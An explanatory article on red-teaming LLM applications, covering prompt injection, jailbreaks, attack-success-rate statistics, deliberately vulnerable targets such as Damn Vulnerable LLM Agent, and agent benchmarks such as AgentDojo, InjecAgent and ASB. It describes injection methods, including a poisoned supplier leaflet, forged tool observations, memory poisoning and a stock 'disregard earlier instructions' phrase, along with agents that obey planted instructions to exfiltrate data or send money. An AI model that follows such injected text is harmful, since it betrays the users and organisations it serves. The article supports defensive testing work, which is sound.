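# Red-teaming LLM applications: vulnerable test targets, attack catalogues and the comparability of results

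## What is tested when an LLM application is attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text, and an LLM application is a product that combines such a model with instructions, data sources, tools and filters. Examples include customer-service chatbots, email assistants and coding agents. Red teaming means deliberately attacking such a product to find out how it fails, ideally before malicious attackers do. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the adversary and a blue team fixed the weaknesses. The practice spread to cybersecurity and then to AI development. Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. The team had examined more than 100 products by October 2024, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming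 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

Many teams now report the outcome as the percentage of attacks that succeeded. That percentage applies to the target of the test, which is one application in one fixed configuration, so it is of little use to a reader who doesn't know what the target consisted of.

### A help-desk assistant and its parts

Staff at a mid-sized company might take their IT questions to a chat assistant that can search the company's documents and send email. An employee tells it that her laptop screen is broken, asks how to get a new one, and asks it to file the request.

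Her message first passes through an input filter, a classifier or a list of patterns that screens for abusive or sensitive content. The application's code then assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to answer from company documents, keep answers short and not discuss salaries. The employee's message follows. The model first outputs a request to call a tool, here the document search. Ordinary code runs the search and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). One passage comes from the hardware policy and another from a warranty leaflet that the laptop supplier wrote. The model then requests a second tool call, to email the hardware desk, and writes a reply to the employee. An output filter can inspect the email request and the reply before either message is sent.

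IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from a Singapore government agency, lists the typical components of an LLM application as the model, system prompt, knowledge base, input filter and output filter. An assistant that takes actions also needs tools and permissions. It searches with somebody's access rights and sends email from somebody's account. If the developer gave the assistant an account that can open every folder, an intern's question can pull up the payroll, and no property of the model prevents it.

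The model receives the system prompt, the employee's question, the hardware policy and the supplier's leaflet as one run of text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*, a framework for testing agents against hostile data, that models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the boundaries and training the model to respect them, but this doesn't guarantee separation the way a database does when it keeps a query apart from its parameters.

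### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer wants it to refuse. For example, an employee jailbreaks the help-desk assistant if they get it to write a convincing phishing message by claiming that the message is for a training exercise.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the chat window, for instance to override the system prompt and obtain salary bands. In indirect injection, the text arrives through data that the application reads. For example, someone with access to a supplier's leaflet adds an instruction to it. Weeks later, an employee asks about her broken screen, and the search passes that instruction to the model. The employee is the victim, and she may never see the attack. Greshake (2023), in *Not what you've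 signed up for*, noted that earlier work had assumed the attacker was the person typing, and demonstrated indirect injection against real products, including Bing's chat. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) treats the developer's prompt as trusted and retrieved documents, web pages and the results of tool calls as untrusted. Its example is a job applicant whose CV contains an instruction to recommend him.

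IMDA notes that people commonly call direct injections jailbreaks, whereas Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming*, the documentation of an open-source testing tool, distinguishes the two. Promptfoo's distinction is useful in practice because a jailbreak has to overcome the model's training to refuse harmful requests, while an indirect injection may contain nothing visibly harmful. The help-desk assistant, for example, is meant to send emails with attachments, so an instruction to send one is an attack only because of where it came from.

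This is also why the same model can be safe in one product and exploitable in another. If the assistant has neither search nor an email tool, an outsider cannot get text in front of the model. With search alone, a doctored leaflet can corrupt the answer, which can be harmful in itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an email summariser that a scammer's message could induce to show its user a malicious link. With both search and email, the leaflet can make the assistant send company data out of the building. If the email tool is restricted to internal addresses, the model may still follow the planted instruction, but the data stays inside.

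Published figures show the same dependence. VentureBeat reported, from AI company Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6, that injection attacks failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The two settings differ in several respects, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. In a more controlled comparison, Anthropic ran an automated attacker against Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser and varied only the safeguards around the model. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Quoting the 8.0% as the risk of the finished product would therefore overstate it more than fivefold.

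### One test, from the task to the record

A test of the help-desk assistant needs a legitimate task and an attacker's goal. Here, the task is the employee's laptop request, and the goal is to get the staff directory sent to an address outside the company.

The tester next chooses the injection surface, the place where the hostile text enters. The supplier's leaflet is a fair choice because an outsider could write it, but the search must also return it for this question. Otherwise the attack fails and the tester learns nothing about the assistant's resistance. Debenedetti and colleagues store the correct sequence of tool calls for each task so that they can place the injection in data the agent will actually read. Where the full path is hard to reproduce, IMDA allows the tester to paste the poisoned passage straight into the model's input. This shortcut skips retrieval and any checks on incoming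 documents, which may be the parts that would have stopped the attack.

The harness, the code that runs the test, then loads a fresh copy of the document store containing the altered leaflet, connects the email tool to a dummy mailbox and submits the employee's question to the assistant.

Afterwards, a judge decides what happened. For this test, the judge can be a few lines of code that check the mailbox to see whether the directory went to the attacker's address and whether the laptop request reached the hardware desk. Debenedetti and colleagues prefer such checks to an LLM judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. Many goals leave no such trace, however. To judge whether a reply gives usable phishing advice, testers have to assess the text itself, using keyword lists, trained classifiers or a second LLM. *Building Safe GenAI Applications*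 (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) surveys these options. Keyword lists miss paraphrases, and classifiers struggle with kinds of harm absent from their training data. Microsoft's red team has found that LLM judges become less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

The record should hold both verdicts and everything needed to repeat the run: model version, system prompt, filters, permissions, the altered document, the number of attempts and the full log of tool calls. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that researchers often can't repair a flawed comparison afterwards unless they logged their data in fine detail. They had to run new experiments for their own paper for that reason.

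### Three rates from one set of tests

A single run gives a yes or a no. To measure rates, a tester might write 20 legitimate tasks and five attacker goals, then pair every task with every goal to make 100 cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant completes 18 of the 20 tasks when it is not under attack, and that one attempt at each of the 100 attacked cases gives the following results.

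| | Attacker's goal achieved | Attacker's goal not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's task completed | 9 | 69 |
| Employee's task not completed | 3 | 19 |

Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the assistant completes when there is no attack, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved, under a stated rule for attempts and success. Here it is 9 plus 3, or 12%. Utility under attack is the share of legitimate tasks completed while an attack is present, here 9 plus 69, or 78%. Debenedetti and colleagues use a stricter version that also requires no harmful side effects, which excludes the nine cases in the top left corner and leaves 69%. Those nine are arguably the worst outcomes in the table, because the employee gets her laptop and has no reason to suspect anything.

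None of the three rates means much alone. An assistant that never sends email has an ASR of zero for this goal but is useless. Incompetence can also look like security in less obvious ways. Debenedetti and colleagues found that, among the models of 2024, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. The 19 cases in which neither the user nor the attacker got what they wanted also need careful interpretation. In some, the attack disrupted the assistant's work, while in others the assistant would have failed the user's task anyway, as the benign utility of 90% indicates.

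The term "attack success rate" can also mislead, because the rate usually counts goals rather than individual attacks, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. If the tester tries each of the 100 cases ten times and counts a success whenever any of the ten tries works, the denominator stays at 100 and the rate goes up. Anthropic's browser figures above are an exception, because the company computed them as a percentage of the attacks each model encountered.

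### Searching for a weakness and measuring one

Suppose a tester spends a week attacking the help-desk assistant, dropping attacks that fail and pursuing those that look promising, and gets it to reveal the staff directory once. One success is enough to show that the weakness exists and to justify fixing it, however many attempts failed. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". Verma and colleagues compare it to looking for bugs and writing new test cases for them, and compare ordinary evaluation to running existing tests.

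Measurement, by contrast, requires the tester to fix the cases, the number of attempts and the rule for success beforehand and not change them. Ready-made collections of harmful requests, such as HarmBench, exist partly for this purpose. The resulting rates can be compared, for example between last month's version of the assistant and this month's, provided that they estimate the same underlying quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues take this condition from measurement theory in the social sciences.

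Practitioners disagree about which of these activities should be called red teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that red teaming is not safety benchmarking, because benchmarks can only measure harms that somebody has already defined. Promptfoo presents a quantitative measure of risk as red teaming's distinguishing feature. This disagreement matters less than a mistake it makes easy, which is reporting the hit rate of a search as if it were a measurement. The tester might have had one success in 40 tries that week or one in 400, depending on her patience and how early she had the right idea. She can get a measurement by running the leaflet that worked, without altering it, 50 times against an unchanged assistant and counting the successes.

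### What repeated attempts do to a rate

Real attackers rarely stop at one attempt. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, all of *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

At *p* = 0.05, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, in ten attempts and about 95% in sixty. An attack with an ASR of 5% on single attempts is therefore very likely to succeed at least once a week if the supplier's leaflet turns up in sixty conversations a week. Cutting *p* to 0.005 lowers the chance over sixty attempts to 26%, and an attacker then needs about 600 attempts to reach 95%.

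The same formula gives the number of tests needed to catch a rare failure. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. That looks too low. If the prompts are independent, 10,000 would turn up at least one such failure only 63% of the time, and reaching 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000.

Independence with a constant *p* is a strong assumption, and published results don't fit it. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. From 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The most likely explanation is that *p* varies from case to case. Suppose half the cases have *p* = 0.1 and the other half can't be broken at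 all. The average is still 5%, but ten attempts now succeed in 33% of cases instead of 40%, and sixty attempts in 50% instead of 95%, because more attempts don't help against the unbreakable half. An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, since his later attempts are better than his first. A sixty-attempt rate therefore has to be measured, because it can't be reliably calculated from a single-attempt rate.

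Later models do better. For Claude Opus 5, the system card quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, while the formula predicts about 3% for 15. In the browser, the success rate was zero across 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the same formula, if attackers could break 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 independent ones would still record no successful attacks about one time in twenty.

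## Applications built with known flaws

A tester who attacks a help-desk assistant for a week and finds four weaknesses doesn't know whether she has found all of them or a tenth of them. A deliberately vulnerable application reduces that uncertainty because its developers planted the weaknesses and recorded where they are. Evaluators can then check what a tool or person finds against that list.

### Teaching, checking tools and benchmarking

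Web security had applications built with known flaws long before LLMs. *WebGoat*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, is mainly for teaching. In a lesson, students learn about a flaw, exploit it and then see possible fixes. One example is SQL injection, in which a database executes text that an attacker typed into a form. OWASP says professionals also need a platform with known flaws to check that their tools work as advertised. The project team hopes to add benchmarking as a third use.

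Students learning from an application with known flaws need flaws they can exploit every time and a solution to consult when stuck. OWASP's *Juice Shop*, an insecure online shop, comes with a guide whose appendix gives step-by-step solutions to every challenge.

Someone checking a tool needs a complete list of flaws, and teaching applications don't always have one. According to its *security policy*, Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA) contains undocumented flaws as well as documented ones, so that users can discover some for themselves. If a scanner reports an undocumented flaw, a tester who relies on the list will count a correct finding as a false alarm. Deliberate flaws can also be mistaken for accidental ones. In 2023 somebody obtained an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities for one of DVWA's deliberate flaws, and the developers had to get it corrected.

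A benchmark ranks tools against each other, so the flaws built into it should resemble those in real products, and the tools shouldn't have access to the solutions beforehand. Published solutions are a particular problem when the attacking tool is an LLM, because its training data may include them. *VAST* (Wan, 2026), a benchmark for LLM agents that attack web services, lists this exposure as a design risk but doesn't measure whether any model had memorised solutions.

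Some features serve all three purposes. OWASP's *Juice Shop* has a score board that tracks which challenges an attacker has solved, so the tester doesn't have to write a judge. The project is also still maintained, and OWASP's *Vulnerable Web Applications Directory* lists a contribution from April 2026.

### What eleven web scanners missed

A web scanner crawls a site to find its pages and input fields, sends inputs that might trigger a flaw, and checks the responses for signs of one. Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010), in *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, studied why such scanners miss so many flaws. They rejected WebGoat as a target because it was built for teaching, and another application because it was so well known that some scanners might be optimised for it. An old release of a real program was also unsuitable, because nobody knows how many flaws it has beyond the known ones, so the share that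 a scanner missed can't be calculated.

They therefore built WackoPicko, a working site for sharing and selling photos, with 16 planted flaws. They ran 11 scanners on it, eight commercial and three open-source, and restored the server to the same state before every run. Each scanner ran in three configurations. In the first, it got only the address of the home page. In the second, it also got a working login. In the third, a person first browsed to the vulnerable pages and completed steps such as uploading and buying a picture while the scanner recorded the traffic.

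None of the eleven scanners found more than six of the 16 flaws in any configuration, and eight flaws were missed by all of them. A group of students with average security skills found 15.

The logs were more informative than the totals. Reaching one flaw required uploading a picture, which no scanner managed without a human demonstration. The scanner NTOSpider logged in to the administrator's account with the password "admin" but didn't report the weak password. Another scanner, Webinspect, posted a comment that exploited a different flaw but didn't report that flaw. A miss can therefore mean that the scanner never reached the flaw, never sent the right input, or failed to detect that its attack had worked. Testers can identify a miss from the answer key, but they need detailed logs to find the cause, and each cause requires a different repair.

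False alarms varied even more than misses. Starting from the home page alone, Webinspect found five planted flaws and raised 215 false alarms, while Milescan found one planted flaw and raised none. Most false alarms across all the scanners were reports of leaked server file paths, and many of these came from ordinary links that a scanner had misread.

Doupé and colleagues also ranked the scanners by giving each flaw points for how hard it was to detect and reach, though they called the points subjective. Acunetix came first with 14 points, ahead of three scanners with 13, and its vendor has used the ranking in marketing. Burp would have come first if the command-line injection flaw, which only Burp found, had been worth two more points, so the counts of flaws found are much more reliable than the ranking.

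### Recall and precision with twelve planted flaws

Suppose the tester builds a copy of the help-desk assistant with 12 planted flaws and runs an automated scanner for LLM applications on it. The scanner reports 15 distinct findings, of which nine match planted flaws. Two rates summarise this result:

- Recall is the share of planted flaws that the scanner found, here 9 of 12, or 75%.
- Precision is the share of findings that are real flaws, here 9 of 15, or 60%.

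She then investigates the six findings that match nothing on her list. Four are false alarms, but two are real weaknesses that she introduced by accident. Precision rises to 11 of 15, or 73%. Recall against the planted flaws stays at 75%, but recall against all flaws in the application remains unknown, because there may be other accidental flaws that neither she nor the scanner has noticed.

She also has to merge duplicates before counting, because LLM attacks are easy to rephrase. If the scanner had reported each of the nine planted flaws in five different wordings, alongside the same six unmatched findings, counting every report separately would give a precision of 45 out of 51, or 88%.

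Twelve flaws is also a small number. Even if they were a random sample of the flaws such assistants have, a recall of 9 out of 12 would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The tester chose flaws that she knew how to plant, so the uncertainty is greater than that range suggests.

### Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent and its relatives

Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent is a chatbot for an imaginary bank. It grew out of a challenge that the security company WithSecure created for a capture-the-flag contest at BSides London in 2023. Players in these contests attack a system to obtain hidden items called flags.

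The chatbot follows a pattern called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The model writes a thought, names an action and receives a tool's output, called an observation. It repeats this cycle until it can answer. When a customer asks for her transactions, the model calls a tool that returns the logged-in customer's ID. It passes this ID to a second tool, which looks up the transactions in a database.

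The second tool has two flaws in its ordinary code. It accepts whatever ID the model supplies without checking who is logged in, and it lets a specially written ID change the database query. The customer can't call the tool herself, so she has to exploit both flaws through the model. She can, for example, type a message laid out like the agent's own record, with a forged observation that contains someone else's ID. The model may mistake the forgery for real tool output and act on it.

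*Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent* has two flags, according to its documentation as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. The player gets the first by making the agent retrieve another customer's transactions and the second by extracting a user's password from the database. Both are specific pieces of data, so a short program could check for success by searching the agent's replies for them.

The original version of Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent required GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo because GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't use the tools reliably. Later versions also run on local models, but according to Starlog's *Inside the Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent*, small ones often break the agent's cycle of thoughts and actions before anyone can attack it. In early 2026, SourcePulse's tracker page *damn-vulnerable-llm-agent* classed the project as inactive and said its code had last changed six months earlier.

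Another target, LLMGoat, comes with a default model that runs on the tester's own machine, so no provider can change the model between two tests. But it serves only one user at a time, so repeating attacks many times is slow. AI-Goat is a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and OWASP's FinBot is a contest built around an agent that processes vendors' invoices.

Damn Vulnerable AI Agent is perhaps the most useful design for checking tools, because its agents have different levels of security. Socket's *damn vulnerable ai agent* lists, among others, LegacyBot, which has every flaw switched on; RAGBot, which is vulnerable to poisoned documents; and SecureBot, a hardened reference version. SecureBot can serve as a control. If a scanner reports about as many problems in SecureBot as in LegacyBot, most of its findings are probably false alarms.

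### Flaws that fire only sometimes

WackoPicko's flaws are in program code, and most such flaws give the same result for the same input, whereas an LLM may respond differently each time. According to its documentation, the model in Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent sometimes refuses to show the stolen data even when the attack has worked up to that point.

This makes recall depend on chance as well as on the quality of the scanner. Suppose that six of the 12 flaws in the help-desk copy fire every time, and that the other six fire in 30% of attempts. A perfect scanner, which sends exactly the right attack for every flaw once, will find 7.8 flaws on average, a recall of 65%. In about one run in eight it will find only six, and in about one in four it will find nine or more, with no change to the scanner or the target. Five attempts per flaw would raise its average recall to 92%, according to the formula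 for repeated attempts. Two scanners can therefore be compared fairly only if both had the same number of attempts.

The tester can deal with this by writing one reference attack for each flaw and measuring its success rate over about 50 runs, as with the supplier's leaflet, before she tests any scanner. Missing a flaw that the reference attack triggers 98% of the time then counts heavily against a scanner, while a single miss on a flaw it triggers 30% of the time means very little.

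A few repetitions aren't enough for this purpose. Wan's validation runs each reference attack three times and requires all three to succeed. This is reasonable for conventional software, though Wan acknowledges that even there it doesn't prove that a timing-dependent flaw will fire on every run. In an LLM application, a flaw that fires 70% of the time would pass the same check about one time in three.

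### When someone replaces the model

Planted flaws can also become harder to exploit, or disappear, when the model changes but the code stays the same. The bank chatbot's transaction tool lacks a login check whichever model calls it, and a tester can confirm this by calling the tool directly with another customer's ID. But whether an outsider can exploit the missing check depends on the model. A newer model might ignore forged observations that GPT-4 accepted, and a scanner that relies on them would then miss a flaw it could find with GPT-4. Flaws that consist entirely of the model's behaviour, such as repeating its system prompt, can disappear entirely.

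Replacing the model can also add flaws. A more capable model may understand instructions in an encoding that the old model couldn't read or, as the results of Debenedetti and colleagues suggest, complete an attacker's task that the old model would have failed to complete. These new flaws aren't on the tester's list of known flaws, so a scanner that finds them will appear to have poor precision.

An answer key for an LLM application is therefore valid for only one version of the model. After the model is replaced, the tester has to rerun every reference attack on both the application and the hardened control. For example, Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent becomes a different target when it runs on a current model instead of GPT-4, and its documented solutions may not work.

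### Planted flaws that only looked real

An attack on a planted flaw can succeed every time and still have little to do with the real flaw that the planted one represents. Wan's benchmark contains an unusually explicit example, although its targets are web services rather than LLM applications. The same problem can arise wherever developers plant flaws.

Wan converted published vulnerabilities into 88 scenarios, which a program rendered into 1,597 individual targets. Each target had to pass four automatic checks:

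- A normal user can complete legitimate work without seeing protected data.
- A reference attack succeeds.
- Incomplete or incorrect attacks fail.
- With a patch switched on, the reference attack fails and legitimate work continues.

All 1,597 targets passed. Wan then read the code of 12 later additions line by line. None fully matched its original label, and Wan withdrew seven and kept the other five with narrower descriptions.

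One withdrawn scenario only simulated an attack that gives full administrator rights on a Linux machine. Its code checked the attacker's request for particular strings and returned a success message, and the only program it ever started was one that does nothing. Another returned a copy of an administrator-only file from memory, without opening the file it was supposed to expose. In a third, the patch didn't fully repair the flaw, so an attacker could get the same result by a slightly different route. The automatic checks missed these problems because they tried only the attacks that the developer had supplied.

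Such a target can credit an agent with a break-in that never took place if the agent happens to produce the expected string. It can also fail to credit an agent that uses a different command, even if that command would work on a real machine. The same mistake is easy to make with an LLM application. A copy of the help-desk assistant that prints "directory sent" whenever a document contains a certain phrase could pass all four checks without sending any email. A judge that inspects the dummy mailbox would catch the problem.

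Wan deserves credit for publishing the audit, but Wan also wrote the benchmark, and the audit came after some of the model tests. One withdrawn scenario had already been used in those tests, so Wan had to remove its results. The other 76 scenarios got only an automated scan, which confirms that the expected kinds of function call appear in the code. Wan concedes that the scan can't show that an attacker's input reaches those calls. Seven of the 12 additions were defective, but they were more ambitious than the other scenarios, so the defect rate among the others is unknown.

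Whether a model can exploit a flaw also depends on what surrounds it. Wan tested deepseek-v4-pro on nine flaws that it could attack directly, and it exploited seven. When Wan put the same nine behind a sequence of business procedures, such as creating matching records and finalising a draft, the model exploited none. In a separate test on 30 targets with procedures of this kind, three models succeeded in a total of 12 of 90 runs when given only the service's own description of itself, 14 of 90 with a general hint, and 76 of 90 with a written guide to the procedure.

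Wan invented these procedures for the benchmark and doesn't claim that real products combine them in this way. The low scores therefore mostly reflect how hard it was to work out an artificial procedure, and would be a poor guide to how dangerous the underlying flaws are. Teaching applications have the opposite bias because they tend to make the flaw easy to reach.

### Keeping attacks inside the testbed

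A vulnerable application endangers the computer that runs it. OWASP advises WebGoat's users to disconnect from the internet, and by default the program accepts connections only from the same machine. DVWA's developers recommend running it in a virtual machine whose network settings make it hard for outsiders to connect.

These precautions mainly protect against intruders, but an LLM testbed also needs to keep attacks from reaching outside systems. A student who works through WebGoat by hand knows which machine she is attacking, whereas an automated attacker with network access may follow a link or guess an address and start attacking somebody else's system. The target can also cause damage, because an assistant connected to a real mail server will send real email. DVWA's recommended network setting doesn't prevent this, since it normally still allows the virtual machine to open outside connections.

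Disconnecting the target from the network solves the problem only if the model runs locally, as in LLMGoat. A target that uses a hosted model, such as the original Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent, needs a connection to the model provider. The tester can block all other outgoing traffic, and should check the block before the test by trying to reach a forbidden address.

Wan's targets run with a guard that rejects any connection beyond the local machine. Wan also removes most of the host's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. However, the guard works inside the Python interpreter, not in the operating system, so a program written in another language could bypass it. If the attacker can run arbitrary commands, the tester needs a firewall outside the testbed.

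Tests of data theft also need somewhere to send the stolen data. The help-desk test uses a dummy mailbox, and WebGoat has a companion program, WebWolf, that simulates the attacker's computer. WebWolf has a mail client, file hosting and a page that displays incoming requests.

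## Simulated environments that score attacks on agents

The vulnerable bank chatbot reveals other customers' transactions because its developers deliberately left out a login check. Most benchmarks for agents (LLM applications that choose and call tools over several steps) have no such flaw in their code. Their email, calendar and payment tools work properly, and their data looks ordinary except for an instruction that an outsider has added to an email or web page. The weakness these benchmarks test is the agent's tendency to follow that instruction.

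Planted flaws mainly serve to judge a scanner or a human tester. Users of a simulated environment normally run the same attacks against different agents, so the score describes the agent. An agent that ignored every injected instruction would bring the ASR to zero without any repair to the environment.

### How AgentDojo runs a test

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, has four suites. Each simulates one kind of work and has its own tools, data, user tasks and injection tasks (the attacker's goals). Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same suite gives 629 cases.

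| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The inbox or bank account is a set of data objects in memory, and the tools are short functions that read or change them. Some of the text in these objects, such as the body of an email, contains placeholders for an injection. A test has four steps:

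1. The framework looks up which tools the user task requires and finds the placeholders in what those tools will return.
2. An attack function takes the attacker's goal and writes a text for each of these placeholders, so that the injection sits inside a realistic email or file.
3. The agent receives the user's request and calls tools until it has an answer. Some tasks take as many as 18 calls.
4. Two short programs inspect the outcome. One compares the data before and after the run, reads the agent's answer and decides whether the agent completed the user's task. The other decides whether the attacker got what he wanted.

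The two verdicts, together with runs that contain no injection, give the same three rates as the help-desk example: benign utility, utility under attack and ASR.

AgentDojo also runs each injection task as if the user had requested it, as Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. This control helps distinguish agents that resist an injection from agents that can't do the injected task.

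### One pair and its four outcomes

In the banking suite, one user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one attacker wants as much money as possible sent to his own account. The bill is a natural place for the injection, because an outsider could have written it and the agent has to read it. The run can end in four ways:

- The agent pays the bill and ignores the injected instruction. The case counts towards utility under attack.
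- The agent sends the attacker money and never pays the bill. The case counts towards the ASR.
- The agent does neither, perhaps because it stops and warns the user about the file. The case counts towards neither rate, although many bank customers would be happy with this outcome.
- The agent pays the bill and also sends the attacker money. The case counts towards the ASR but not towards utility under attack, if the programs apply the strict definition that rules out harmful side effects.

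How the programs count this last outcome matters, because it is probably common. AgentDojo's main attack is an instruction to do the attacker's task first and then return to the user's.

The published results suggest that some cases counted towards both utility under attack and the attack success rate (ASR). OpenAI's GPT-4o completed the user's task in 69.0% of cases without an attack. With an attack, its utility was 50.1% and the ASR was 47.7%. If no case could count towards both rates, the agent and the attacker would both have failed in only 2.2% of cases. Since the agent fails 31% of the time even without an attack, the attacker would have had to succeed in nearly every case that was too hard for the agent. It is more likely that the two rates overlap, in which case utility under attack overstates how often the user came away unharmed.

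### What AgentDojo's results depend on

Among the models of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest benign utility, 78.2%, with an ASR of 33.9%. Claude 3 Opus was nearly as capable as GPT-4o and much harder to attack, with an ASR of 11.3%. Command R+ had an ASR of only 1.0%, but it completed a quarter of the user tasks. The paper's introduction puts the ASR for the best agents below 25%, but its full results contradict this.

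The wording of the attack mattered more than the choice between these models, so an AgentDojo score describes how an agent performs against a particular attack. Against GPT-4o, the main attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases, while three plainer wordings of the same goals each succeeded in less than 6%. Taking the best of the four wordings for each case added about ten percentage points to the main attack's ASR. Using the correct names for the model and the user raised the ASR by only two points, but getting either name wrong cut it roughly in half.

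Attack success also varied widely between suites. The main attack succeeded in 92% of Slack cases, where the attacker controls much of the text that the tools return. One travel task had an ASR of zero. It required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker, and GPT-4o often did one but never both.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested several defences. The most effective made the agent choose its tools before it read any outside data, which lowered the ASR to 7.5%. This works when the user only wants something read and the attacker needs something sent. In 17% of cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack. For example, an agent that pays bills needs a payment tool, which an attacker could also use.

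Newer models resist injections far better. Hofer and colleagues used an automated method in which one LLM writes an injection and revises it based on the agent's response. On 80 AgentDojo pairs, its ASR was 45.2% against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but only about 5% against GPT-5. They report that the method broke GPT-5 on 30% of pairs within four attempts. Four attempts that each succeed on 5% of pairs can't break more than 20% of them, so the two figures must rest on different ways of counting attempts.

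### Scripted replies in place of a working environment

Some benchmarks script what the tools return, which avoids the work of building a functioning bank or inbox. In *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) assume in every case that the agent has already called the right tool, and give it a fixed reply that contains the attacker's instruction. In one case, a user asks whether a dentist has good reviews, and one of the reviews contains an instruction to book an appointment.

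The benchmark combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. GPT-4 drafted them and the researchers corrected them. About 30% of the attacker instructions lacked a detail that the tool needed, such as the currency for a sale. The researchers filled these gaps because an agent that stopped to ask for the currency would otherwise look secure.

Thirty of the instructions cause direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a front door. These attacks succeed if the agent's next action is the harmful tool call. The other 32 steal data. When the agent requests the data, GPT-4 generates a plausible reply, and the attack succeeds if the agent then sends this data to the attacker.

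A GPT-4 agent that used the ReAct pattern obeyed the attacker in 24% of cases. The rate rose to 47% when Zhan and colleagues began each of the attacker's instructions with a stock phrase that told the agent to disregard everything earlier. The phrase lowered the rate for Claude 2 from 11.4% to 3.4%, perhaps because it made the attack easier to recognise. Versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for tool use obeyed in about 7% of cases with or without the phrase. All these rates exclude responses that the researchers couldn't classify, such as those in the wrong format.

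InjecAgent has no utility score, so an agent that never made a second tool call would have a perfect security result however badly it served its users. Zhan and colleagues rated the relevance and clarity of the agents' replies, but only in an appendix. The rule about the next action can also miss real attacks, such as when an agent checks the user's calendar before booking the unwanted appointment.

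*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more kinds of attack, again with scripted tools. The benchmark has ten agents, including a system administrator, a financial analyst and a medical adviser. Each has five tasks and two legitimate tools. GPT-4 generated 400 attack tools, such as one that secretly exports data, and the attacker can add these to the agent's toolkit. An attack counts as successful if the agent calls the attack tool. Calls have no parameters, and the tool returns a sentence reporting that it worked. ASB therefore can't distinguish an agent that would have sent the right file to the right address from one that would have got the file or address wrong.

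The average ASR across 13 models varied greatly with the place where the attack entered:

- 72.7% when the attacker altered the user's own request
- 27.6% when the instruction arrived in a tool's reply
- 7.9% when the attacker had poisoned the agent's memory of earlier plans
- 42.1% for a hidden trigger in the system prompt
- 84.3% for a combination of the altered request, the tool reply and the poisoned memory

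The two highest figures are for an attacker who can edit what the user types and add tools to the agent, which is far more access than the supplier of a warranty leaflet has. The figure for tool replies covers the attacks most similar to AgentDojo's.

ASB measures how many tasks agents complete without an attack. Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average ASR, 19.0%, but completed no tasks. To expose such cases, Zhang and colleagues multiply the completion rate by the share of attacks that failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed every task and had an average ASR of 56.4%, so it scores 1 × (1 − 0.564), or 43.6%, the highest of the 13 models, while Mixtral scores zero. This product is a reasonable way to rank models, but it can't replace a measure of utility under attack, because ASB doesn't record whether agents still complete the user's task when attacked.

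### Testing a single call to the model

*Breaking Agent Backbones*, by Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), reduces the test further, to one call to the model. Their b3 benchmark compares backbone LLMs, the models on which developers build agents. It is built from threat snapshots, each of which specifies everything the model would receive at one moment of an agent's work, where the attack enters that text, and a rule that scores the output from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to achieving the attacker's aim.

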